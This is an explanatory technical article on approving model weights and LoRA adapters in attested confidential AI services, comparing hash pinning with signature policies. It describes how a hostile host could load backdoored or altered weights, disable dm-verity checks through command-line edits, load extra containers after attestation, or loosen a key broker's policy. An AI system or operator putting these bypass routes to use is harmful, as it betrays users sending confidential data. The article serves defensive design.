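# Approving Model Adapters by Signature or by Exact Hash in Attested AI Services

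## What an attested service proves, and what it loads afterwards

An attested AI service is a hosted AI model that runs inside protected hardware and gives its users cryptographic evidence of the software it started with. It serves people who want to send confidential text, such as medical records or contracts, and who would otherwise have only the operator's word about which program receives it. The evidence describes the machine at the moment it started. The program then reads files of weights (the numbers a model learns in training) from storage, and these determine much of how the model answers. The operator therefore needs a rule for which files the program may load. The rule can either specify the exact files in advance or allow any file signed with a particular key.

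### Hashes, signatures and protected hardware

A cryptographic hash function computes a short string, called a hash and often 32 bytes long, from a file of any size. The same file always gives the same hash. Changing a single bit gives a different one, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. Someone who has the correct 32-byte hash can therefore check whether 140 GB of weights copied from an untrusted disk are the right ones. The hash identifies the file but does not show who made it.

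A digital signature supplies that information. The signer uses a secret private key to compute a signature over the file, in practice over its hash. Anyone may have the linked public key and use it to check the signature. A valid signature proves that somebody with access to the private key signed exactly those bytes. It does not prove that the file is safe or up to date, and one key can sign any number of files, including files created after the public key is handed out.

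A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a computer whose memory the hardware shields from the machine's owner and operating system. A confidential VM is a whole virtual machine that runs this way. *Confidential Inference Systems* (Pattern Labs and Anthropic, 2025), a design guide by a security company and an AI developer, distinguishes three parties to an AI service that uses a TEE: the model owner, the data owner who sends the inputs, and the service provider who runs the machines. Each treats the others as possible attackers. The guide also assumes that an attacker controls everything outside the TEE, including the host machine, the network and the storage that holds the weights. The chipmaker AMD makes a similar assumption for its confidential VMs. *AMD SEV-SNP Attestation* (Powell, 2022) lists a malicious hypervisor (the host software that runs virtual machines) and an altered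 starting image among the threats, and relies on the cloud provider only to keep the machine available.

A user who distrusts the host needs some way to learn what the host actually started. The hardware records this as a measurement, a hash of the software and configuration that the TEE started with. On AMD's chips a separate security processor builds it up page by page as the host loads the machine's initial memory. In slightly simplified form, each step is

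LD := Hash(LD ‖ page ‖ metadata)

where LD is the running value, or launch digest, and ‖ means joining the pieces end to end. Each new value takes in the previous one, so the final digest depends on every page and on their order. A changed kernel or one added start-up option gives a different result. What the pages contain depends on the product. In a system described in Edgeless Systems' *AMD SEV-SNP attestation*, the measurement covers the operating system kernel, the small initial file system and the kernel's command line. The command line is useful because an operator can write the hash of a longer configuration file into it, which brings that file under the measurement too.

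The hardware signs an attestation report that gives the measurement to outside parties. AMD's report also contains security version numbers (SVNs) for the firmware, which increase with security fixes, and a 64-byte field that software inside the VM can fill with any data. The chip signs the report with a key derived from the firmware versions and a secret unique to that chip. AMD certifies the key, and a chain of certificates leads back to AMD's root. The report can be trusted only if AMD's hardware and keys are sound. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list theft of the attestation keys and flaws in memory isolation among the risks that an operator inherits.

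The relying party is whoever checks the attestation report before sending data or releasing a key. The term comes from *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues), the Internet Engineering Task Force's general architecture for remote attestation. The architecture distinguishes the machine that produces evidence, the verifier that compares the evidence with known good values, and the relying party that acts on the result. One program can be both verifier and relying party, and in an AI service the client's software often is.

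### One request from client to model

Tinfoil's *Attestation Architecture* describes how the company serves AI models from confidential VMs. Before any machine starts, an automated build turns a public configuration file into a release, computes the measurement that a correct machine should show, and publishes it in a transparency log, a public append-only record whose operator cannot delete or alter entries without detection. When a machine starts, the processor measures the firmware, the kernel and the initial file system. The start-up code then checks the configuration file on disk against the hash in the measured command line. It also checks an attestation from each graphics processor, and the machine does not start if that check fails.

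The software inside the VM generates a key pair for encrypted connections, keeps the private key in protected memory, and ties the public key to the attestation report. The client's software fetches the report and follows the certificates back to AMD's root. It then fetches the published measurement, checks the signatures on it, and compares it with the measurement in the report. Next, it opens an encrypted connection and confirms that the server's public key matches the attested one. Without this last check, a dishonest operator could forward a genuine attestation report from one machine while receiving the data on another. The client sends the prompt only after all these checks pass. In Tinfoil's service, the prompt goes first to a router in its own TEE, which verifies the machine that holds the model before forwarding anything to it.

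The client isn't always the only relying party. If the model owner encrypts the stored weights, the TEE needs a key to decrypt them. It can get the key from a key broker, a service that releases keys, policies or other secrets to a TEE after checking its attestation report. In the design from Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the TEE sends an attestation document containing a temporary public key. The broker verifies the document and encrypts the decryption key so that only that TEE can recover it.

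### The gap after launch

The client in this exchange now knows what started, but not yet which model will answer. Tinfoil (2026) explains that the hardware measures the state at launch and the machine reads the weights from disk afterwards, so a basic attestation report doesn't cover them.

This is partly a result of good design. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend that the program in the TEE be a generic loader that doesn't depend on any particular model, so that one audited program can serve many models and rarely needs to change. Two machines running that program can then show the same measurement while holding different weights. Under the usual threat model, the attacker controls the storage that the weights come from.

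A newer attestation report does little to show what a service has loaded since launch. A relying party can send a nonce, a fresh random number, for the TEE to include in the signed statement, which proves that the signing happened after the request. But Birkholz and colleagues point out that the values inside may be much older than the signature, and that the machine's state can change immediately after signing. AMD's chips take the measurement at launch, so a report signed a month later carries the same measurement whether the service has since loaded no adapters or a thousand.

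The host could use this freedom to serve a cheaper copy of the model with its weights rounded to fewer bits, which is one of Tinfoil's examples. An attacker could do more harm by altering the file to include a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input includes a trigger. Such tampering is hard to notice because a model is, as Google (2025) describes it, an uninspectable collection of weights.

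The remedy is to measure the rule along with the program. Tinfoil's measured configuration includes the expected hash of the weights and the code that checks the data against it, so attestation at launch also constrains what the machine can read later. Tinfoil uses a hash tree, which lets the kernel check each disk block as it is read. The attested loader is the measured program inside the TEE that decides whether a file may be loaded. A client that recognises the measurement and has read the corresponding code and configuration knows which rule the loader applies. This works for any artifact, meaning a file that changes what the model does when loaded, such as full weights, a fine-tuned variant or an adapter.

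### Adapters and hot swaps

Adapters make the rule matter every day, because services load them so often. An adapter here means one produced by low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a method that fine-tunes a model by training a small set of additional weights while leaving the original ones alone. For each weight matrix W that it changes, the adapted model uses

W′ = W + (α/r)BA

If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The rank r is far smaller than d or k, and the constant α sets the strength of the change. Because of these shapes, B and A together contain far fewer numbers than W. For example, a square matrix with 12,288 rows, a size used in OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3, contains about 151 million numbers. At rank 4, B and A together contain 98,304, or one for every 1,536 in the original.

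*LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021), which introduced the method, adapted only some of GPT-3's matrices at this rank and cut the file for each task from 350 GB to 35 MB. One hundred adapted versions then need about 354 GB of storage, including the base model, compared with 35 TB for a hundred full copies. Adapters are often larger. *Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters in Distributed LLM Inference Systems* (Jaiswal, Arun and colleagues, 2025) puts the usual size at around 1% of the base model, or 2 GB for a 200 GB model. Adapters also grow with rank. In Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, adapters for a model with 8 billion parameters range from 3 million parameters at rank 1 to 700 million at rank 256.

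Small files can change a model a great deal. In the same experiments, Thinking Machines, an AI company, found that LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized instruction and reasoning datasets. In reinforcement learning, LoRA matched it even at rank 1. It would therefore be a mistake for an approval rule to treat full weights as the real model and a 35 MB adapter as a minor setting.

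A server can add an adapter's (α/r)BA to W once and later subtract it to recover the original, or it can leave W alone and compute the adapter's contribution separately for each request. The second method lets requests for many adapters share one copy of the base model. Jaiswal and colleagues, several of them at Microsoft, studied an unnamed company with over a thousand adapters in production. Each of its servers holds only some of them, since copying them all to every machine would waste memory. For one model, five adapters drew more than 70% of the week's requests, while demand for the rest rose and fell.

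A hot swap loads, replaces or removes an artifact while the service keeps running. The widely used open-source server vLLM does this through its web interface, and vLLM's *LoRA Adapters* documents the steps. The operator first sets an environment variable that permits changes at runtime. A request to `/v1/load_lora_adapter` then gives the adapter's name and the path to its files. The server reads the files and confirms, and clients can then select the adapter by putting its name in the model field of their requests. A request to `/v1/unload_lora_adapter` removes it. With the option `load_inplace`, new weights replace old ones under the same name, so a client that keeps using that name gets a different model. Optional plugins can load an adapter when the first request for an unfamiliar name arrives.

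None of these documented requests includes a hash or a signature. vLLM's developers warn against using the feature in production outside an isolated, fully trusted environment. A TEE that reads its files from the host's disk is not such an environment unless something checks the files first.

AMD's *LoRA Adapters*, the documentation for its AIM Engine serving software, describes how adapter files reach a service before the server loads them. In dynamic mode, an operator edits a list of adapters attached to a running service. For each new entry, a separate job downloads the files into a scratch directory called `.staging`, verifies them, and moves them into the live directory with a single rename. The rename is atomic (it happens completely or not at all), so the server should never find a half-written adapter. The serving container has read-only access to its own service's directory and can't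 see the others. The server is designed to pick up each adapter as it lands, although AMD notes that the component inside the container is still unfinished. When an operator removes an entry from the list, another job deletes that adapter's directory. In static mode, the set is fixed at creation, and a running server would keep an adapter in memory until restart even after its files had been deleted.

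These steps protect against accidents such as interrupted downloads, but they offer less protection against a hostile host. A read-only mount stops the container from changing the files, but whoever controls the disk can still change them after the job has verified them. In an attested service, the deciding check therefore has to happen inside the TEE, on the bytes the server will use.

### Two rules for the loader

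Under hash pinning, the loader accepts only artifacts whose hashes are on a list fixed in the measured configuration. When a load request arrives, the loader copies the file into protected memory, computes its hash and loads the file only if the hash is on the list. To approve a new artifact, the operator adds its hash to the list. This changes the measurement, because the list is part of what the hardware measures.

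Under a signature policy, the measured configuration holds one or more approved public keys and any limits on what each key may approve, such as a particular base model. The loader accepts any artifact that has a valid signature from one of these keys and falls within that key's limits. The holder of the private key can approve a new artifact by signing it, without changing the measurement. Some versions of the policy require an entry in a transparency log, either in addition to the signature or in place of a fixed signing key.

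### A running example

A hypothetical service illustrates the two rules. Its operator runs one base model on 40 confidential VMs and offers 200 customer adapters of 35 MB each, the size Hu and colleagues reported for a GPT-3 adapter. Each adapter gets a new version every week. Fifty outside organisations check the attestation report.

The operator has 200 new files to approve each week, or 10,400 a year, which averages one about every 50 minutes. The full set takes up only 7 GB, so every machine can keep it in memory. If they all do, the fleet loads adapters 8,000 times a week. The base model and the serving software change much less often. Each of the 50 organisations keeps its own record of the measurement it expects, and its software refuses to send data to any machine whose attestation report contains a different one.

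## Approving artifacts by exact hash

Copying the file into protected memory and hashing it there works well for a 35 MB adapter. A base model of several hundred gigabytes may not fit there all at once, and reading it from disk twice, first to hash it and then to load it, lets a hostile host alter the file between the two reads. Large files therefore need to be checked piece by piece with a hash tree.

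### Hash trees and dm-verity

The Linux component dm-verity checks every block that programs read from a read-only disk. The Linux kernel documentation's *dm-verity* page describes the format. A build tool divides the disk into 4,096-byte blocks and hashes each one with SHA-256, which produces a 32-byte hash. It packs these hashes into new 4,096-byte blocks, 128 to a block, then hashes and packs those blocks the same way until a single block remains. The hash of that block is the root hash. The tool also chooses a fixed value, called a salt, at the start and includes it in the input to every hash.

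Each hash block covers 128 blocks beneath it, so the tree has an arity of 128 and each level is 1/128 the size of the one below. The whole tree adds

1/128 + 1/128² + 1/128³ + … = 1/127 ≈ 0.79%

to the size of the data. The lowest level of hashes accounts for nearly all of this, so the percentage hardly depends on the size of the model. A disk of 32,768 blocks, for example, needs 256 hash blocks at the lowest level, 2 above them and 1 at the top. That makes 259, or 0.79% of the data. Tinfoil measured about 0.8% on models from 549 MB to 554 GB. For the largest of them the tree takes up about 4.4 GB. It is also shallow: the model has some 135 million data blocks, but only four levels of hash blocks lie between any of them and the root hash.

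When the server reads a block, the kernel hashes it and compares the result with the hash stored in the tree. It then checks the block containing that hash against the level above, and so on up to the root hash. If any hash doesn't match, the server receives an error instead of data. An attacker who alters the weights and recomputes the tree ends up with a different root hash, so the read still fails. The tree can't confirm its own root hash, so in an attested service the root hash has to come from the measured configuration.

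Two of dm-verity's options would undo this protection. With `ignore_corruption`, the kernel logs a bad block but still passes it on. With `check_at_most_once`, it checks each data block only on the first read, which saves work on slow machines but could let a hostile host supply the right block once and an altered one later. Reviewers of a pinned configuration need to read these settings as well as the root hash.

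The relying party also has to check a measurement that covers all of the start-up options. AWS's *Attestable AMIs* describes Amazon machine images that keep a dm-verity root hash of the operating system's files on the kernel command line. The GitHub Advisory Database's *nitro-tpm-pcr-compute may allow kernel command line modification by an account operator* (2025) describes a flaw in how customers checked these images. If a machine ran without Secure Boot, a firmware feature that restricts which software may start, someone with control of the cloud account could add text to the command line and switch the integrity check off. The root hash stayed in place, and PCR4, one of the registers that record measurements, kept its expected value. The added text affected only another register, PCR12. A key-release policy that checked neither PCR12 nor the register for Secure Boot could therefore release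 a key to the altered machine. Amazon's corrected tool also gives customers the PCR12 value to check.

### Modelwrap

Tinfoil's open-source tool Modelwrap applies dm-verity to model weights. It downloads a model at a specific commit (a version with its own hash) from Hugging Face, a public host for model files. It checks the files against Hugging Face's checksums and writes them into an image in EROFS, a read-only Linux filesystem. Then it builds the hash tree and outputs the root hash.

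Anyone who repeats these steps should get the same root hash, but only if every byte of the image is identical, including the order and spacing of the files. As Tinfoil's *Modelwrap* (2026) explains, the tool therefore runs inside a container image with a fixed hash, uses fixed versions of the filesystem software, and derives the salt from the model's name and commit. A later version of that software might arrange the files differently, so Tinfoil numbers each layout and never changes it afterwards, to keep old root hashes reproducible.

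The operator then puts the root hash in the measured configuration. Tinfoil's *Model weights* gives an example for Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google. The entry is about 230 bytes long and contains a name, the Hugging Face commit, and a string that joins the root hash, the data size (62,578,683,904 bytes) and an identifier. Changing one bit of the 62.6 GB image would require a different entry, and therefore a different configuration hash and measurement.

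When the machine starts, software inside the VM sets up dm-verity with the root hash from the configuration. A dm-verity hash tree normally begins with a header that gives the salt and the layout. The host controls the disk and could alter that header, so Modelwrap ignores it. Instead, it takes the data size from the measured entry, recomputes the salt from the model's name and commit, and hardcodes the other parameters. The server then reads the weights as ordinary files, so Tinfoil can run vLLM unmodified.

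Building an image takes 5 seconds for a 549 MB model, 4 minutes 5 seconds for one of 183 GB, and 13 minutes 25 seconds for one of 554 GB. The two larger builds ran at about 0.7 GB per second. The operator builds the image once for each version, but checking happens every time a machine loads the model. On a fast disk, with nothing already in memory, loading took about 80% longer with dm-verity than without it. Once the weights are in the graphics processor's memory, the server no longer reads them from disk, so checking adds nothing to request time.

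Faster hashing should shorten the loading time. The kernel patch *dm-verity: use 2-way interleaved SHA-256 hashing when supported* (Biggers, 2025) has the processor hash two data blocks at once. Biggers measured roughly 35% higher throughput for uncached reads, though he noted that the figure "jumps around a lot". If Tinfoil's machines gained as much, loading would take 1.8 / 1.35 ≈ 1.33 times as long as it does without checking, so checking would add about 33% to the loading time instead of 80%.

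Tinfoil considered two simpler designs. Building the weights into the VM image would also include them in the measurement, but every model would then need its own image, even though most of the contents are the same. Checking a signature on the files after download leaves the host free to alter the disk afterwards. This problem comes from the timing of the check, so it also affects a whole-file hash that the loader checks only once, and a signature over a root hash would avoid it.

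Modelwrap mounts its images when the machine starts, which suits a base model better than adapters that arrive later. For many small files, Linux offers fs-verity, which builds a hash tree for each file instead of each disk, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *fs-verity* page. A loader can get a file's root hash from the kernel and compare it with the pinned list. More simply, it can read a 35 MB adapter into protected memory, hash it there, and keep that copy.

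A single hash of the base model and adapter together is less suitable for services that swap adapters. In *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026), the TEE hashes a frozen base model and one adapter at startup and reuses that hash in every later attestation. This is efficient if the adapter never changes, but after a hot swap the stored hash would no longer match the running model.

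Whichever method the loader uses, the list of approved hashes should link each hash to an adapter's name. If the list contained only hashes, a hostile operator could load one customer's adapter under another customer's name and still pass every check.

### Parma's execution policy

Modelwrap fixes what a machine can read from a disk that it mounts at startup. Parma handles a harder case, in which an untrusted host keeps sending instructions to the machine. It underlies confidential containers on Azure Container Instances, Microsoft's service for running containers (programs packaged with the files they need). A container's files come in layers that the system stacks into one filesystem. In Parma, the containers run inside a confidential VM, while the software that fetches the layers and issues commands runs on the host. A program in the VM called the guest agent carries out the host's requests.

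*Parma* (Johnson, Volos and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack that a plain attestation report cannot prevent. The host starts the containers the customer expects and waits until the relying party has released a secret, such as a key, based on the report. The host then asks the guest agent to load more containers that give an attacker a way in.

To prevent this, the customer writes an execution policy that lists what the guest agent may do for as long as the VM runs. The host places the policy's hash in a field of AMD's attestation report that nobody can change after launch. It also passes the policy into the VM, which hashes it and compares the result with the hash in the report. The policy covers 17 kinds of action, such as mounting a layer, starting a container, running a command and reading logs. Before the guest agent mounts a layer, it looks for the layer's dm-verity root hash in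 the policy. Before it starts a container, it checks the layer order, command and environment variables against the policy. If a layer's hash is missing from the policy, the request fails with the error "deviceHash not found", which Microsoft lists among the service's common faults.

Johnson and colleagues argue by induction that the system stays within the policy in every future state. In slightly more formal terms than theirs, let s₀ be the state at launch, and let Safe(s) mean that the containers and the user's data are intact and confidential in state s. The argument has four premises:

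1. Safe(s₀) holds. The hardware has measured the VM, the guest agent and the policy, and the relying party has checked the result.
2. The host can change the state only by requesting one of the listed actions, and the guest agent consults the policy on each request.
3. If Safe(s) holds and the policy allows an action in s, then Safe also holds in the state that follows.
4. No action can change the policy, since any change would have had to happen before the measurement.

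Safe therefore holds after any number of actions, so a relying party that checks a report once can draw a conclusion about future states.

The logic is sound, so any doubt must concern the premises. The claim that the host has no other way in depends on AMD's isolation, a correct guest agent, and a whole Linux kernel, which the researchers say contains much code that Parma does not need. To support the claim that allowed actions are safe, they say they designed the checks carefully, but they offer no machine-checked proof. That claim also depends on the customer's policy, because a policy that allowed any command would be measured and enforced perfectly without protecting anyone.

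The Parma paper qualifies its confidentiality guarantee as "*modulo* acceptance of the UVM and the execution policy" (the UVM is the VM that hosts the containers). Parma keeps the system within the policy, but users still have to read the policy and decide whether it treats their data acceptably. *Confidential Container Groups*, a 2024 article for practitioners by Johnson, Volos and colleagues, adds that Parma cannot protect users from a compromised container that the customer itself put in the policy. Similarly, if a backdoored adapter gets onto a list of approved adapters, every machine will accept it.

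None of Parma's 17 actions covers hot-swapping an adapter inside a permitted container. A server such as vLLM can load an adapter through its own web interface without requesting anything from the guest agent. An operator who wants Parma to pin adapters has to deliver each one as a layer with its hash in the policy, or add a loader inside the container that enforces its own list of approved adapters.

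In the researchers' own AI benchmark, NVIDIA's Triton server read the model from encrypted remote storage rather than from a pinned layer, and a second container obtained the key after attestation. Encryption hides the model from the host, but it shows only that someone with the key encrypted the model, not which model it is. The storage's integrity scheme also cannot detect when the host replaces a block with an older version. A pinned root hash rules out old data and any other change.

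The execution policy adds little overhead while the containers run. The researchers compared ordinary containers with the same containers in a confidential VM, first without the policy and then with it. The confidential VM reduced the throughput of the database redis by 18%, and the policy reduced it by a further 1%. For Triton, the reductions were 26% and another 1%. On SPEC2017, a standard set of processor tests, the overhead was 13.1% without the policy and 13.4% with it. Adding the policy slowed the web server nginx by less than 1%.

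These tests measured steady work, but the guest agent consults the policy when the host requests an action, so the results give little guidance on a service that loads adapters 8,000 times a week.

### What weekly updates cost

In the running example, the list is small. Two hundred SHA-256 hashes take 6.4 KB. If each entry also has a name, a source and a size, and takes 230 bytes like a Modelwrap entry, the list comes to 46 KB. Keeping the previous week's versions, in case a customer needs to go back, doubles it to 92 KB. Azure limits an execution policy to 120 KB, so only a little over 500 such entries would fit. In Tinfoil's design, the hardware measures only the hash of the configuration file, so the measured value stays the same size however long the list grows.

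The expense comes from changing the list, because a machine must restart to adopt a new one. All 40 machines have to restart, and all 50 organisations have to record the new measurement. The weekly totals depend on how the operator groups the 200 new adapters:

| How changes ship | New measurements | Machine restarts | Client updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 200 | 8,000 | 10,000 |
| Daily batches | 7 | 280 | 350 |
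| One weekly batch | 1 | 40 | 50 |

If a restart takes ten minutes, including the checked read of the base model, and a new adapter arrives every 50 minutes, shipping each adapter separately uses about 1,330 of the fleet's 6,720 machine-hours each week, or 20%. On average, eight of the 40 machines would be restarting. Daily batches reduce the lost time to 0.7%, but a finished adapter then waits an average of 12 hours before it goes live. A correction to a faulty adapter waits as long unless the operator ships it separately. Removing a hash from the list also requires restarting every machine.

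Clients also have to handle the period when machines are restarting in turn and some report the old measurement while others report the new one. An organisation that accepts only one value during this period will refuse some of the machines. Each organisation therefore needs to add the new value before the restarts begin and delete the old one after they finish, which takes two edits instead of one.

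Key brokers add to the work. Johnson and colleagues note that changing any container image requires updating both the execution policy and every key-release policy tied to it. They consider this desirable in many settings, but list it as a limitation of the design. In the running example, suppose that each of the 200 customers encrypts its own adapter and sets its own rule for releasing the key. Every new measurement then requires 200 edits, one by each customer. The total is 40,000 edits a week if adapters ship singly and 1,400 if they ship in daily batches, even though each customer changed only one adapter.

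Some policy changes have nothing to do with adapters. To fix the vulnerability described in *CVE-2025-59291 Confidential Azure Container Instances Elevation of Privilege Vulnerability*, Microsoft told customers to regenerate their policies with a higher minimum version for one component. Tools can do much of this work. Microsoft's *az confcom* generates a policy from a deployment file and can test whether an existing policy still matches the containers. It also supports signed policy fragments, which introduce approval by signature.

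The operator could also divide the fleet into ten groups of four machines, with 20 adapters in each group. Each new adapter would then require restarting four machines instead of 40, and weekly restarts would fall from 8,000 to 800. An organisation that uses only one group would have 20 new measurements to record each week. However, fixed groups waste capacity when demand is as uneven as Jaiswal and colleagues found.

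Tinfoil automates most of the client's work. Its client software fetches the expected measurement for each release, so nobody at the client's organisation has to enter it by hand. In the service where a router passes requests to the model machines, the router has a fixed, built-in table that links each model to one public code repository. The router looks up the latest release in that repository and admits only machines that match it. Clients check only the router, and its measurement stays the same when the weights are updated. They would see a new measurement if Tinfoil linked a model to a different repository.

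This arrangement would cut the 10,000 client updates in the example to almost none, though the machines would still restart. A client that records a measurement by hand approves one particular list, whereas a client that accepts the latest release trusts whoever can publish releases, and they can change the list without the client's consent. Each model machine still enforces exact hashes, but the client's own rule is much closer to a signature policy.

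### What a hash proves about private weights

For a public model, a root hash connects the running service to files that anyone can examine. A client can take the commit from Tinfoil's public configuration, run Modelwrap on it, and compare the resulting root hash with the pinned one. A match shows that the service has exactly the published weights and not a rounded copy. The published weights could still contain backdoors, but outsiders can test for them.

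The 200 customer adapters in the running example are private, so outsiders cannot recompute their hashes. Modelwrap also supports private weights. The owner builds the image, encrypts it and gives the key only to an attested machine. Modelwrap derives a separate encryption key for each image from a master key and the image's root hash and identifier. The root hash still appears in the measured configuration and changes if anyone changes the weights, so, as Tinfoil says, users can confirm that they get the same model every time without seeing it.

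If an organisation has tested an adapter for a month and its hash has not changed, the results apply to the file running today. The hash gives no information about what the file does. Imamura (2026) notes in *Attestable Audit* that the verifier learns only that "something with this digest is running" (a digest is a hash). For everything else, it has to trust whoever supplied the expected value. In the running example this is the operator, who could list a harmful adapter from the first day and serve it unchanged. Weekly releases weaken even the assurance that the tested file is the one running, since a month of testing covers four different files.

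Imamura proposes a way to attach tested properties to a hash without revealing the weights. A second TEE runs public audit software that hashes the private weight file and runs an agreed test on it, such as a benchmark of resistance to prompt injection (instructions hidden in the input that are meant to divert the model). The hardware then signs a report that links the hash, the test settings and the score. The service runs public server code that hashes the weights it loads and includes that hash in its own attestation. If the hashes in the report and the attestation match, the client knows that the model now answering is the one that received that score.

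A developer can run many audits and show only the favourable signed scores, so Imamura advises clients to specify the tests they require. A developer who hosts the audit also has a reason to forge the result and physical access to the machine. Researchers have extracted attestation keys from current hardware with equipment costing under a thousand dollars, so Imamura recommends a neutral host.

The only implementation so far scans Python scripts for security faults inside a small Intel TEE and has not been applied to model weights. In the example service, each new version has a new hash and needs its own report, so the operator would have to run 200 audits a week on GPUs inside TEEs, in addition to the restarts.

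## Approving artifacts by signature

A signature policy avoids the restarts because a new adapter does not change the measured configuration. In the running example, the operator signs 200 adapters a week, and all 40 machines can load them while serving requests. The 50 organisations have no new measurement to record, and the 200 customers do not need to change their key-release rules. The extra computing is small. Each machine hashes 7 GB of adapters a week, which would take ten seconds even at 0.7 GB per second, the rate at which Tinfoil builds its disk images.

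In return, the holder of the private key can approve a file that is unknown to clients. Clients therefore need to know what the rule allows and who can change it, and that depends largely on where the operator stores the rule.

### What the loader does

The signer usually signs a short statement that contains the hashes of the adapter's files, along with facts such as its name and version. For each load request, the loader inside the TEE then takes these steps:

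1. It obtains the policy, which lists the approved keys, what each key may approve, and the lowest version it may accept. The policy is either in the measured configuration or in a key broker.
2. It fetches the adapter and the signed statement, and copies both into protected memory.
3. It checks the signature on the statement against the approved keys.
4. It checks that the adapter's name is the expected one and that this key may approve it.
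5. It compares the version with the minimum in the policy.
6. It hashes the files in protected memory and compares the results with the hashes in the statement.
7. It passes that same copy to the server.

If any step fails, the loader must stop loading the file. A loader that skips verification when a signature is missing will accept every unsigned file.

Four existing designs put these parts in different places. They approve containers and programs, but a loader for adapters needs the same parts.

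### Confidential Containers: the rule in the key broker

Confidential Containers is an open-source project that runs containers inside confidential VMs. It builds on Kata Containers, which gives containers a small VM of their own. Normally the host downloads the container images and passes the unpacked files into the VM. CNCF TAG Security's *Confidential Containers Self-assessment*, a review for the project's foundation, calls this unsuitable because it exposes the images to an untrusted host. Confidential Containers instead downloads and unpacks the images inside the VM.

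The signature rule is a short JSON file. In the sample from Confidential Containers' *Signed Images*, the `default` entry has the type `reject`, which blocks every image. A second entry makes an exception for one registry, a server that stores container images, and accepts an image from it if the signature matches a public key stored in the key broker. Confidential DevHub's *Configure the Trustee operator*, a workshop guide to the broker software, notes that the exception can be as narrow as one container. An operator can loosen the rule by changing `reject` to `insecureAcceptAnything`, which accepts any image (Trmač, 2016, *CONTAINERS-POLICY.JSON*). Only images from the listed registry would then need signatures.

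The VM first sends its attestation evidence to the broker. According to Kvant Cloud's *Who verifies the verifier?* (2026), a service on the broker's side compares the evidence with known good values, and the broker then applies its own rules about which secrets the workload may have. If both checks succeed, the broker returns the signature policy. The software in the VM looks up the image it is about to run and, if the policy requires a signature, requests the public key from the broker. It starts the container only if the signature is valid.

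The VM finds the right broker through Init-Data, a small configuration file that the operator attaches when the workload starts. It contains the broker's address and certificate, and the address of the signature policy. These details differ between workloads, so Confidential Containers cannot practically build them into the VM image, as its *Policing a Sandbox* explains. The operator adds the file outside the protected environment, where a dishonest administrator could replace it and direct the VM to another broker, so the hardware has to record which file the VM received. According to the project's *Init-Data*, the hash of the file goes into a field of the attestation report at launch on AMD and Intel machines, and the VM fails to start if the file doesn't match. On machines with a virtual security chip, software in the VM records the hash in the register PCR 8 after launch.

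The report thus covers the policy's address but not its text. Whoever administers the broker can replace the public key, or change `reject` to `insecureAcceptAnything`, while every VM continues to report the same measurement. DevHub's guide says the broker needs a restart after such a change, but a service's clients would have no reason to notice it. Red Hat once planned to fix the address in the VM image instead, along with a setting that turns on signature checking, but the measurement would still have covered only the policy's address.

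The same Init-Data file can also contain an agent policy, whose full text the attestation report does cover. This policy controls what the host may ask the VM to do, much like Parma's execution policy. One of the project's samples permits a single image, identified by its exact hash. DevHub's sample lets the host create any container, so the signature policy in the broker is the only check on which images run. DevHub's sample does forbid the host to replace the agent policy after launch.

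An operator can also end up with no signature check. Red Hat's *Chapter 3. Configure*, a setup guide for its version of the broker, says that checking is off by default and marks the line with the policy's address as optional. In Red Hat's *Cosigned pod seems not to work in OSC 1.10.2*, a tester reported that unsigned images ran and passed attestation despite an installed policy that should have rejected every image. Red Hat closed the report as "Won't Do", and the record gives no cause, so this could have been a software fault or a setup mistake. An operator could detect either one by trying to load an unsigned file.

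The signature check applies to container images, so it covers an adapter only if the adapter is packaged in an image. Files on an attached volume need a separate check. Edgeless Systems notes that Contrast, its product for confidential containers, does not check the integrity of volumes other than the container's root volume.

### Google Confidential Space: a key fingerprint in the access condition

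Confidential Space is a Google service that lets organisations run a program on shared data without showing the data to one another. Google explains its signature option with two fictional banks, Primus, which owns customer data, and Secundus, which writes and runs a program that queries it. Under the older method, Primus listed the hash of the program's image in its access condition, so it had to edit the condition for every release. With the signature option, the condition instead contains the fingerprint (a hash) of a public key. Primus audits each release and signs it with the matching private key, so the condition stays the same.

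When the program runs, Confidential Space searches for signatures on its image in the repositories that the operator has listed. It sends them to Google's attestation verifier, which checks them and adds the valid ones to a signed token that describes the machine and the program. The program presents this token to Primus's identity service, which compares it with Primus's condition. In simplified form, the condition is

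```
software == 'CONFIDENTIAL_SPACE'
&& 'STABLE' in support_attributes
&& '<account running the program>' in service_accounts
&& 'ECDSA_P256_SHA256:<key fingerprint>' in image_signatures
```

If all four lines hold, the program receives credentials for the encrypted customer data and the key to decrypt it.

This rule controls the release of data, so an unsigned image can start but never receives the customer data. A model owner could protect an encrypted adapter in the same way, by releasing its key only to server software with a particular signature. This would not stop the server from loading a different, unencrypted adapter from the host's disk.

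The evidence covers neither the text of the condition nor its address. The condition is in Primus's own cloud project, where anyone with the right permissions can change it without affecting the token. That is reasonable for Primus, which wrote the rule and is also the relying party. Google maintains that switching from hashes to a key does not reduce security because the trust boundaries stay the same. Other parties who see the token can still learn exactly what ran, since Google Cloud's *Attestation assertions* lists the image's hash as a separate claim next to its signatures.

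### Azure policy fragments: issuer, feed and minimum SVN

On Azure, a customer who uses Parma's execution policy can delegate part of it through a policy fragment, a separate signed file that lists additional containers the VM may run. Microsoft's command-line tool creates a fragment from an image or a configuration file. The issuer provides a private key with its certificate chain, a feed and an SVN. The feed is the fragment's location in a registry, typically the same as the image name, and the SVN should rise with each release.

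The tool then generates an import statement, which the customer puts in the main policy. The VM accepts a fragment f if

issuer(f) = I and feed(f) = F and SVN(f) ≥ m

where I, F and m are the issuer, feed and minimum SVN in the import statement.

The import statement is part of the main policy, and the attestation report contains that policy's hash, so the report covers the text of the rule. An administrator who substituted another issuer or lowered the minimum would change the measurement. The report doesn't cover fragments that arrive later, so the issuer can publish a fragment with new containers tomorrow and the VM will accept it under the same measurement. If the minimum is 1 and the issuer has reached SVN 7, the host can supply any of the seven releases. To rule out the old ones, the customer has to raise the minimum, which changes the measurement.

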